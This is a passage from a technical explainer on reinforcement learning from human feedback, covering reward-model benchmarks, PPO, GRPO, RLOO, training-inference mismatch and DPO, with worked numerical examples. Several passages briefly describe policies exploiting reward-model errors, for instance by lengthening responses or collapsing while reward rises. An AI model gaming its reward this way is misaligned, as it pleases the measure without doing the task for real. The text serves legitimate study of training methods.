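Generative reward models keep a language model's ability to write text. The model receives a prompt, two responses and instructions for judging, then writes a critique followed by a verdict. Developers can use an existing model as it is or train it further, usually by rewarding verdicts that match human choices.

A model can earn that reward by guessing, since there are only two possible verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same responses. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct verdict, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. For a specialised model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 44%. In one case, a model chose the better of two essays on the French Revolution for its clearer structure and called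 both factually correct, but the human critic had found historical errors in the other essay. The percentages are rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro also compared the critiques, and the team checked this method on only 49 examples.

Their remedy is to give a bonus when the verdict is right and the critique also makes the main points of the human one. Few examples have human critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for the rest. With this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, rose from 71.3% to 73.8%. The effect on policies was larger. The team trained one policy with each version of the reward model and had four language models judge them head to head. On average, the policy from the new version won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. The margin ranged from 23 points with one judge to under 6 with two others.

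According to Lambert's textbook, generative models tend to score lower than conventional ones on reward-model tests. Wang, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the gap depends on model size. Across seven benchmarks, a conventional model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7% and one with 70 billion averaged 71.8%. In an existing family of generative models, the average rose from 57.6% at 7 billion parameters to 70.4% at 32 billion. But the two conventional models come from different developers and used different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. Generative models also take more computation to run, because they write a page of text while a conventional model computes one number.

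### Held-out accuracy and RewardBench 2

The simplest test of a reward model is the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. Noise in the labels limits this figure. If each label is right 84% of the time, as the agreement between OpenAI's labellers would imply, even a perfect model would match only about 84% of them. Accuracy therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model. Bai and colleagues' reward model reached 67% to 74% on crowdworkers' choices, while Nikulkov's ordinary reward models reached 84% to 93.5% on a public dataset, with larger models scoring higher.

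Benchmarks let researchers compare reward models on the same examples. The first widely used one, RewardBench (2024), consists of 2,985 pairs, and leading models soon scored highly on it. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, so models are less likely to have trained on them. Models that led on the first version scored 20 or more points lower on the second.

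The benchmark has six parts:

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether the model notices false statements.
- Precise instructions (160) uses requests such as "Answer without the letter u", which a program can check.
- Mathematics (183) ranges from school geometry to college calculus.
- Safety (450) tests whether the model favours refusal or compliance in the right cases.
- Focus (495) sets an on-topic answer against answers to a slightly different request.
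- Ties (102) uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the differences among right answers should be smaller than the gap between right and wrong.

The overall score is the plain average of the six parts, so the 102 ties questions count as much as the 495 on focus. These are some of the results that Malik and colleagues published:

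| Model | Type | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Single score | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | Language model as judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
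| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | Single score | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The top-scoring model is one of the smallest in the table, so careful training data can evidently make up for a lot of size. Models still do worst on precise instructions. *BiArbiter* (November 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that scores 95.6 on focus but only 44.4 on precise instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database with results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. However, the general-purpose judges in the table date from 2025, so their scores don't show how well the newest models would do.

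Papers often report different scores for the same model because researchers change the rules of the test. On RewardBench 2, Wang, Wang and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.2, over eight points below its score in the table, and INF-ORM 80.7, about four points above its score in the table.

### Does a better reward model produce a better policy?

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its results in practice depends on what developers use the model for. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its best-of-n results was 0.87. This is to be expected, since both involve picking the best of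 a few finished responses.

A higher benchmark score doesn't reliably make a reward model better for training a policy. The same team used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by PPO. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, as long as they came from the same family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. When the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, the policy did much worse, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved it. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train a reward model from their own model, instead of downloading the top one.

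Other teams have also found only a weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, a higher score on the first RewardBench was associated with a worse policy. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best policy, but a higher RewardBench score did not always help, and training with the 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise rewards by making responses longer. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative reward models with similar benchmark accuracy were used to train the same initial policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. Such collapses usually happen because the policy exploits errors in the reward,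 which a fixed set of test responses may never reveal.

Accuracy also does not measure how much each error affects a particular policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically in a simplified setting with a single prompt. At each moment, training favours a response in proportion to its probability multiplied by its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward). An error on a response the policy almost never writes therefore has little effect.

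Some reward model errors help training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre response worth 0.6 with probability 0.5, a bad one worth 0 with probability 0.49, and an excellent one worth 1 with probability 0.01. The average reward is 0.31. The push towards a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, so it is 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.69 ≈ 0.007 for the excellent one. The policy drifts towards the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average drops to 0.01, and only the excellent response has a positive push.

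Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build versions of ranking accuracy that weight each mistake by the harm it is likely to do in training. In experiments with three families of open models, the weighted versions usually correlated with the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A developer choosing between two decent reward models still has to train a policy with each to find out which is better.

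## Optimising the language model against the reward

### The best possible policy

With a trained reward model in hand, developers can begin the reinforcement learning itself. For a prompt x and responses y, it maximises the penalised reward

J(π) = average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Written as a sum over every possible response, the objective is

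J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Since r equals β ln(e^(r/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) × ln(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β))).

The sum would be a KL divergence if the products π_ref × e^(r/β) added up to 1. Dividing each product by their total, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution, π*, and gives

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

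The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π* itself:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Suppose the reference model can write only three responses to the Moon-landing prompt. With β at 1, the three products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They add up to 2.154, and dividing each product by that total gives the fourth column.

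| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical account | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Simple but dry account | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simple and vivid account | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | 0.50 | | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL divergence in nats | 0 | | 0.30 | 1.06 |

With β at 1, the best policy still writes the vivid account only about a third of the time. A policy that always wrote it would get a reward of 2 but diverge from the reference model by ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Its objective would be −0.30, compared with 0.50 for the unchanged reference model and 0.77 for the best policy.

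The formula multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(score gap/β). When β is 1, this factor equals the odds that the Bradley–Terry model gives of a labeller preferring the higher-scoring response. As in reward-model training, adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Here, the extra factor also appears in Z(x) and cancels. A response that the reference model never writes keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

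In practice, β is much smaller than 1. With β at 0.1, a one-point gap in reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 for InstructGPT, which makes the factor about 5 × 10²¹. At such values, the exact optimal policy would produce the top-scoring response almost every time. Developers stop training long before the policy reaches that optimum, so the formula describes the direction of training better than its end point.

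No program can compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token responses. DPO rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels, while reinforcement learning approaches π* through many small updates on sampled responses.

Staying close to the starting model also seems to protect abilities that the reward does not measure. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who trained models on new tasks and measured how much they forgot of earlier tasks. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task alone, closely predicted the forgetting (R² = 0.96). Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning when both performed equally well on the new task. The researchers traced the difference to reinforcement learning's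 use of the model's own responses, which keeps each update close to what the model already does.

### Policy gradients

To improve the policy, the program needs the gradient of the average reward: a list with one number per parameter that gives how fast the average would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The average reward is Σ π(y | x) r(x, y). The scores do not depend on the policy's parameters, so only the probabilities change, and the gradient is

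Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x).

This is still a sum over every possible response. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇ln π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π ∇ln π. Substituting this produces

Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇ln π(y | x),

which is the average of r(x, y) ∇ln π(y | x) over responses drawn from the policy. A program can estimate an average from a sample. It draws some responses, multiplies each one's ∇ln π by its reward, and takes the mean.

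The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Each response therefore needs the same calculation as in supervised fine-tuning, except that the policy generated the text and the reward weights the update. A negative weight makes the response less likely. The reward model supplies only a number, so the program doesn't need to differentiate through it. Replacing r with r − β ln(π/π_ref) adds the KL penalty. Differentiating the extra logarithm adds a term whose average is zero.

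The policy-gradient estimate is unbiased but noisy, and the noise gets worse when all the rewards are large. Suppose a policy writes one of two responses with equal probability, A with reward 11 and B with reward 10. Let a single parameter be the log-odds of A, so that ∇ln π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Drawing A gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and drawing B gives 10 × −0.5 = −5. The average is 0.25, which slightly favours A, but each single-draw estimate is at least 20 times that size, and half of the draws give the wrong sign.

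Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from each reward fixes this. A now gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, so every draw gives exactly the right answer. The average stays the same because for any baseline b,

Σ π(y | x) × b × ∇ln π(y | x) = b × ∇Σ π(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total cannot change. The proof requires that the baseline b does not depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from, though it may depend on the prompt. In a token-by-token version, it may also depend on the tokens so far. The reward minus the baseline is an estimate of the advantage.

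Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE. The later algorithms differ mainly in how they set the baseline and limit the size of an update.

### PPO, step by step

PPO learns its baseline and limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. The program holds four networks in memory:

- the policy, which it trains;
- the reference model, which stays frozen;
- the reward model, which also stays frozen;
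- the value function, which it trains to predict, at each token, how much reward the rest of the response will bring.

The value function is usually another copy of a language model that outputs a single number. Lambert reports that OpenAI initialised InstructGPT's value function from the reward model and that later developers did the same.

The policy writes a response to each prompt in the batch, and the program records the probability of every token. The reward model then scores the responses. Developers cap the length of responses, which cuts some off before they are finished. Reward models give unpredictable scores to such text, so developers usually score only responses that reach an end marker and give the others a fixed penalty.

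Every token receives a reward of −β × (ln π − ln π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to it. The last token also receives the reward model's score. In the earlier two-token example, the policy gave "People" a probability of 0.9 and "Apollo" 0.1, while the reference model gave each 0.5. With β at 0.1, drawing "People" subtracts 0.1 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.059 points, and drawing "Apollo" adds 0.161 points. Over many draws, the average penalty is β times the KL divergence of 0.37 nats, which the program never has to compute in full.

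**Estimating advantages.** The value function lets PPO assign different amounts of credit to the tokens in a response. Suppose a response has three tokens and a final score of 2, and ignore the KL penalty. Before the first, second and third tokens, the value function predicts a total reward of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5. The first token lowers the prediction by 0.5, the second raises it by 1.0, and the third brings a final score 0.5 above the last prediction.

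One option is to use these changes as the advantages. They vary little from sample to sample but are wrong whenever the value function is wrong. Another is to subtract each prediction from the final score of 2. This does not depend on later predictions, but it gives every token credit for any luck that followed. Generalised advantage estimation mixes the two by adding the later changes to each change, with the next token's change multiplied by λ, the one after by λ², and so on.

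| Token | Prediction before it | Change | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.48 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A common setting is 0.95. At that value, the first token in this example gets credit for most of what followed, even though the prediction fell after that token. Reinforcement learning in games usually also discounts later rewards, but RLHF developers rarely do this, because the score covers the whole response and there is no reason to value its first words differently from its last.

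**Updating with a clipped ratio.** Sampling is slow, so developers often make several updates with one batch. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO therefore computes, for each token, the ratio ρ of its probability under the current policy to its probability when the policy wrote it. With advantage A and a limit ε, it maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

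where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. The table works this out with ε at 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Ratio ρ | Advantage | ρ × A | Clipped ratio × A | Smaller value | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 (clipped) | None |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 (not clipped) | Training lowers its probability |
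| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 (not clipped) | Training raises its probability |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 (clipped) | None |

Clipping removes the gradient only when the policy has already moved far enough in the right direction. In the first row, the token was good and its probability has already risen by 30%. The clipped value is fixed at 2.4, so its gradient is zero and the token no longer contributes to the update. In the second row, the token was bad but has become more likely, perhaps because of an update on another response. The full gradient remains and lowers the token's probability.

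The upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach it, because a 20% rise would take its probability above 1. Lambert notes that this can stop a policy from learning rare but important tokens, such as a key step in an argument. One variant, DAPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28. Another, CISPO, clips the ratio but uses it only as a weight on the token's gradient, so every token still contributes to the update.

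The program also adjusts the value function to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. It then discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy.

PPO's ratio compares the policy with itself a few updates ago, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, the model from before reinforcement learning. Many small updates can each stay within the clipping range and still take the policy far from the reference model. If developers make only one update per batch, every ratio equals 1 and clipping never applies. Lambert reports that a single update per batch is common with language models, and the KL penalty is then the main restraint. Practice varies, however. The open model Tülu 3 used four passes of updates per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable, while DAPO makes 16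 updates per batch.

### Groups of responses in place of a value function

A value function takes a lot of memory, and Lambert notes that researchers have not settled on the best way to train one from a language model. A simpler way to get a baseline is to have the policy generate several responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) gives each response a baseline equal to the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Leaving the response out keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because the baseline does not depend on that response. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average reward of all the responses in the group from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four responses to one prompt have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average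 is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87.

| Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −2 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3 | 1.60 |

The RLOO advantages are 4/3 of the differences in the fourth column. For a group of G responses, the factor is G/(G − 1), which a change in the learning rate can offset. GRPO therefore differs from RLOO only in its clipping, its treatment of the KL penalty, and its division by the standard deviation.

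That division matters most when the rewards are close together. With rewards of 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, the standard deviation is 0.07 and the GRPO advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The best response gets nearly as large an advantage as the response that scored 6 in the first group, although the reward model predicts that labellers would prefer it to the worst one only 55% of the time. With RLOO its advantage would be 0.13. A learned reward model makes small errors on every response, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn those errors into large updates.

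Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards helps when responses are simply right or wrong. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. If four are correct, each has an advantage of 1 with the division and 0.5 without it. The division therefore gives relatively more weight to rare successes on hard problems. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, and Lambert notes that this gives up some of that signal. The argument for dropping it looks stronger for RLHF with a reward model, because near-ties are common and carry little information.

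Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so a wrong sentence in a good answer is reinforced as much as the rest. Sampling many responses compensates for this, since a phrase that tends to lower the reward will appear more often in the lower-scoring responses of a group. If all the responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

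RLOO sums the KL penalty over the response and subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO usually adds it to the loss as a separate term instead. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipped ratio, which RLOO in its basic form does not use.

Implementers must also choose how to average the loss over tokens. GRPO's original formula averages within each response first and then across responses, so each token in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as a token in a 100-token response. When both responses are bad, training pushes the policy away from each token of the long one less strongly, which can encourage rambling. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch removes this effect but gives long responses more influence overall. Lambert does not recommend one method for every case, and the effect of the choice can depend on how the software splits a batch into smaller pieces.

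### Settings and curves to watch

Early RLHF programs often adjusted β during training, raising it when the measured KL divergence went above a target and lowering it when the divergence fell below. Lambert reports that most now keep it fixed. A suitable value depends on the reward model, because doubling all the scores has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so developers cannot simply copy a β from one project to another. Some rescale the scores to a standard range, which makes values of β easier to compare.

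Larger batches make the gradient estimate less noisy. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent responses, so halving the error takes four times as many responses. Responses to one prompt are less informative than the same number spread over different prompts, but RLOO and GRPO need several responses per prompt to compute a baseline. InstructGPT's training used about 256,000 responses in batches of 512, or about 500 batches.

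Theory gives little help in choosing the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A rate that is too low wastes the computation spent generating samples, while one that is too high changes the policy so much that the advantages just computed no longer apply. For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates over a wide range, searching more finely around the best, then repeating the best few settings with different random seeds. Developing a recipe through such searches often takes far more computation than the final few runs, and can take 10 to 100 times as much.

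Training should stop well short of the mathematical optimum, so the developer also has to choose when to stop. They can fix the number of batches, limit the KL divergence, or save copies during training and choose among them with separate tests. The reward is a poor guide because the policy may be raising it by exploiting the reward model's errors. Longer training is often safer with verifiable rewards. After releasing the reasoning model Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as an improved version.

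The loss, which people watch in pretraining, is not much use here. At the first update on a batch all the ratios are 1 and the advantages average about zero, so the policy's loss is near zero however good or bad the policy is. These curves are more informative:

| Curve | Usual course | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Rises quickly, then more slowly | A sudden fall, or a rise while the responses read worse |
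| KL divergence from the reference model | Rises gradually | A sudden jump |
| Clip fraction, the share of ratios outside the clipping range | Low, and zero with one update per batch | A high or growing share, which suggests steps that are too large |
| Response length and share of responses cut off | Changes slowly | Steady growth towards the cap |
| Value function's error (PPO only) | Falls early in training | Stays high, so the baseline removes little noise |
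| Share of groups with equal rewards (RLOO and GRPO) | Low enough to leave useful contrast | Most groups, so most sampling is wasted |

The clip fraction slightly overstates the effect of clipping, because it also counts tokens whose gradient survives, such as the one in the second row of the clipping table. Developers also need to tell whether poor results come from a weak training recipe or a bug in the code. Lambert checks for this by running a fixed set of benchmarks on every model. Scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU barely change in normal post-training, so a drop of 10 to 20 points usually indicates a bug.

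### Sampling and training at the same time

Lambert describes reinforcement learning at the leading companies in late 2026 as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput. Large runs use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks.

In the simplest arrangement, the policy writes a whole batch of responses, training updates the policy, and the cycle repeats. Training on each batch can't start until the slowest response is finished. If most responses take 1,000 tokens and one takes 20,000, the chips that wrote the short ones may stand idle for 95% of the sampling time. The wait can be especially long for reasoning models, which can write 100,000 tokens or more, and for agents, whose tasks can last for hours.

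Asynchronous training avoids the wait by dividing the chips into two groups. One generates responses continuously, while the other trains on whichever responses are ready and sends out new parameters at intervals. With in-flight updates, the new parameters arrive while responses are still being generated, so different parts of one response can come from different versions of the policy. The drawback of asynchronous training is that some training data come from an out-of-date policy. In the training run for *s³* (2026), a system in which several agents work together, the developers accepted responses at most four updates old.

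The two groups of chips compute different probabilities even when their parameters are identical. Sampling runs on an inference engine, which is software built to generate text quickly, and training runs on a separate engine built to compute gradients. The two engines add numbers in different orders and often store them with different precision, which changes the rounding. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) give the example of a 4-bit format in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down to 2. The developers of *s³* stored the parameters in 8 bits for the agents' sampling and did most of the training arithmetic in 16 bits.

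*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average gap between the two engines' token probabilities is small, but the largest gap is up to 1.0, which means that one engine gave a probability near 1 to a token that the other gave a probability near 0. The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A rounding difference can cause a different sub-network to be selected, which changes everything computed afterwards.

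### Correcting the mismatch

Importance sampling corrects such errors in principle. The program multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the training engine's probability to the sampling engine's, so tokens that the sampling engine produced too often count for less. This ratio compares two engines running the same policy. *QaRL* (2026) stresses that it is separate from PPO's ratio, which compares a newer policy with an older one on the same engine. Lambert advises recomputing the old probabilities on the training engine to keep the two ratios separate. Otherwise PPO's ratio differs from 1 before any update, and rounding errors affect the clipping.

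Exact correction removes bias, but it can add enough noise to outweigh that benefit. For a whole response the ratios multiply, so a ratio of 1.001 at each of 10,000 tokens gives a weight of about 22,000. Correcting token by token avoids this product, but individual tokens can still have extreme ratios. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the ratios in a trained mixture-of-experts model and found that exact correction raised their bound on the gradient's squared error to more than twenty times the uncorrected value.

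Developers therefore limit the ratio and accept some bias. Truncated importance sampling caps it, often at 2. IcePop ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a range, by default 0.5 to 5. Other developers reduce the mismatch itself, by using a more precise 16-bit format on both engines or by making the training engine use the same sub-networks as the sampler.

Yu and colleagues object that a fixed limit mostly affects tokens the model is unsure about. Suppose the training engine's odds for a token are twice the sampler's. If the training engine gives the token a probability of 0.99, the ratio of that probability to the sampler's is 1.01, but if it gives 0.1, the ratio is 1.9. A cap of 1.5 would affect only the second case, even though the engines disagree equally in both. Their method uses a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability and λ is here a constant that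 sets how much disagreement to allow. It had the highest average over five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models they trained.

Marek and Ryabinin locate the main danger in a small bias that repeats at every step, which they call drift. Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B, and both earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The training engine gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. With the log-odds of A as the parameter, ∇ln π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the average push is

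0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Training therefore makes A more likely for no reason. The sampler then receives the new parameters and again gives A a slightly higher probability than the training engine does, so the error grows. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this drift, but using the group average as the baseline does not eliminate it. Some openings of a response lead to better results than others, so the expected advantage after them is not zero.

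Their remedy, score centering, subtracts the average push of 0.1 from each token's ∇ln π. A then gives 0.4 and B gives −0.6, so the average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Unlike a ratio, this correction is the same whichever token the sampler draws, so it adds no large random weights. The exact average requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary, but storing only the 128 highest probabilities worked as well in their tests. The two kinds of correction can also be combined. In *s³*, the developers used IcePop to ignore extreme tokens and score centering to remove the remaining drift.

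Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering on models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. When they stored the 30-billion-parameter sampler at slightly reduced precision, uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 steps and did as well as the corrected versions. The advantage of score centering appeared as they reduced the precision further. They found it hard to produce a natural mismatch severe enough to distinguish the best methods in a short experiment, which they think is because drift takes time to build up. Lambert reports that many leading labs quietly use score centering.

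These experiments trained models on mathematics and number puzzles with automatic checks, not on human preferences. The mismatch arises before any reward is calculated, so using a reward model does not prevent it. But a typical RLHF run on short chat responses has fewer tokens over which errors can compound and less reason to use stale samples. A developer who samples and trains at the same precision may also see little benefit from any of these corrections.

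## Simpler procedures and other sources of reward

PPO with a reward model takes a lot of compute and is hard to tune, and many projects don't need all of it. Best-of-n sampling skips the reinforcement learning, while DPO needs no separate reward model. Developers can also keep the training algorithm but take the reward from a language model's judgement or an automatic check.

### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

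Best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference model, uses a reward model without training the policy at all.

The returned responses follow a different distribution from single draws, so best-of-n has a KL divergence from the reference model even though no parameter changes. To calculate it, let u be the probability that a single draw scores lower than a given response. If no single response is very likely, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one draw, and has density n × uⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n draws. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

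KL = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. With n = 16, this gives 2.773 − 0.938 ≈ 1.84 nats for the whole response.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model can give just two answers, each with probability 0.5, then always giving the better one produces a KL divergence from the original model of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The paper also showed that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. With n = 16, if no response has a probability above one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The formula therefore works well for long answers but badly for yes-or-no questions.

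The best-of-n response beats a single sampled response at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as measured by the scores of the reward model that selected it.

| n | KL divergence in nats (upper bound) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n won at least as often as reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. But best-of-n takes n times the sampling for every answer, and it cannot move far from the reference model. Reaching a KL divergence of 18.4 nats, as in the earlier 50-token example, would take about 270 million samples. Best-of-n also depends on the model already writing good responses fairly often. If one response in a thousand is good, 16 samples include a good one only 1.6% of the time.

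Rejection sampling moves the extra computation of best-of-n from use to training. The developers run best-of-n on a set of training prompts, then fine-tune the model on the selected responses as if they were demonstrations. Meta did this for Llama 2. The method is as simple and stable as supervised fine-tuning, but with n = 16 it discards 15 of the 16 responses to each prompt.

### Deriving DPO

DPO also learns from the rejected response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective,

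π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

Any policy can therefore be read as the optimum for some reward, and this formula recovers that reward from the policy's probabilities. The obstacle is Z(x), the sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β ln Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. With A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one, the reward model's loss, −ln σ(r(A) − r(B)), becomes

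L = −ln σ(β ln(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β ln(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))).

This holds for the numbers in the earlier Moon-landing table. With β at 1, the best policy raised the probability of the dry account from 0.3 to 0.38 and cut that of the technical one from 0.6 to 0.28. The formula gives ln(0.38/0.3) − ln(0.28/0.6) = 0.24 + 0.76 = 1.00, which is the gap between their rewards.

The policy starts training as a copy of the reference model, so every implied reward is zero and the loss is 0.69. Each update makes A more likely and B less likely, weighted by β times the probability that the implied rewards give to the wrong choice. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

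DPO trains with only the policy and the reference model, without sampling from the policy. It therefore takes much less compute than PPO, which also runs a reward model and a value function and spends much of its time sampling.

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses have changed relative to each other. If β is 0.1 and the policy doubles A's probability and halves B's, the loss is 0.63. It is also 0.63 if A's probability halves and B's falls to an eighth of its original value, even though both responses have become less likely and some other text more likely.

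*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third, and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss. The KL-penalised objective rules this policy out because the KL penalty would be infinite. The effect was milder in the paper's small simulation, where the probability of a response that appeared in no comparison rose from 0.11 to 0.23 under DPO.

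### DPO compared with PPO

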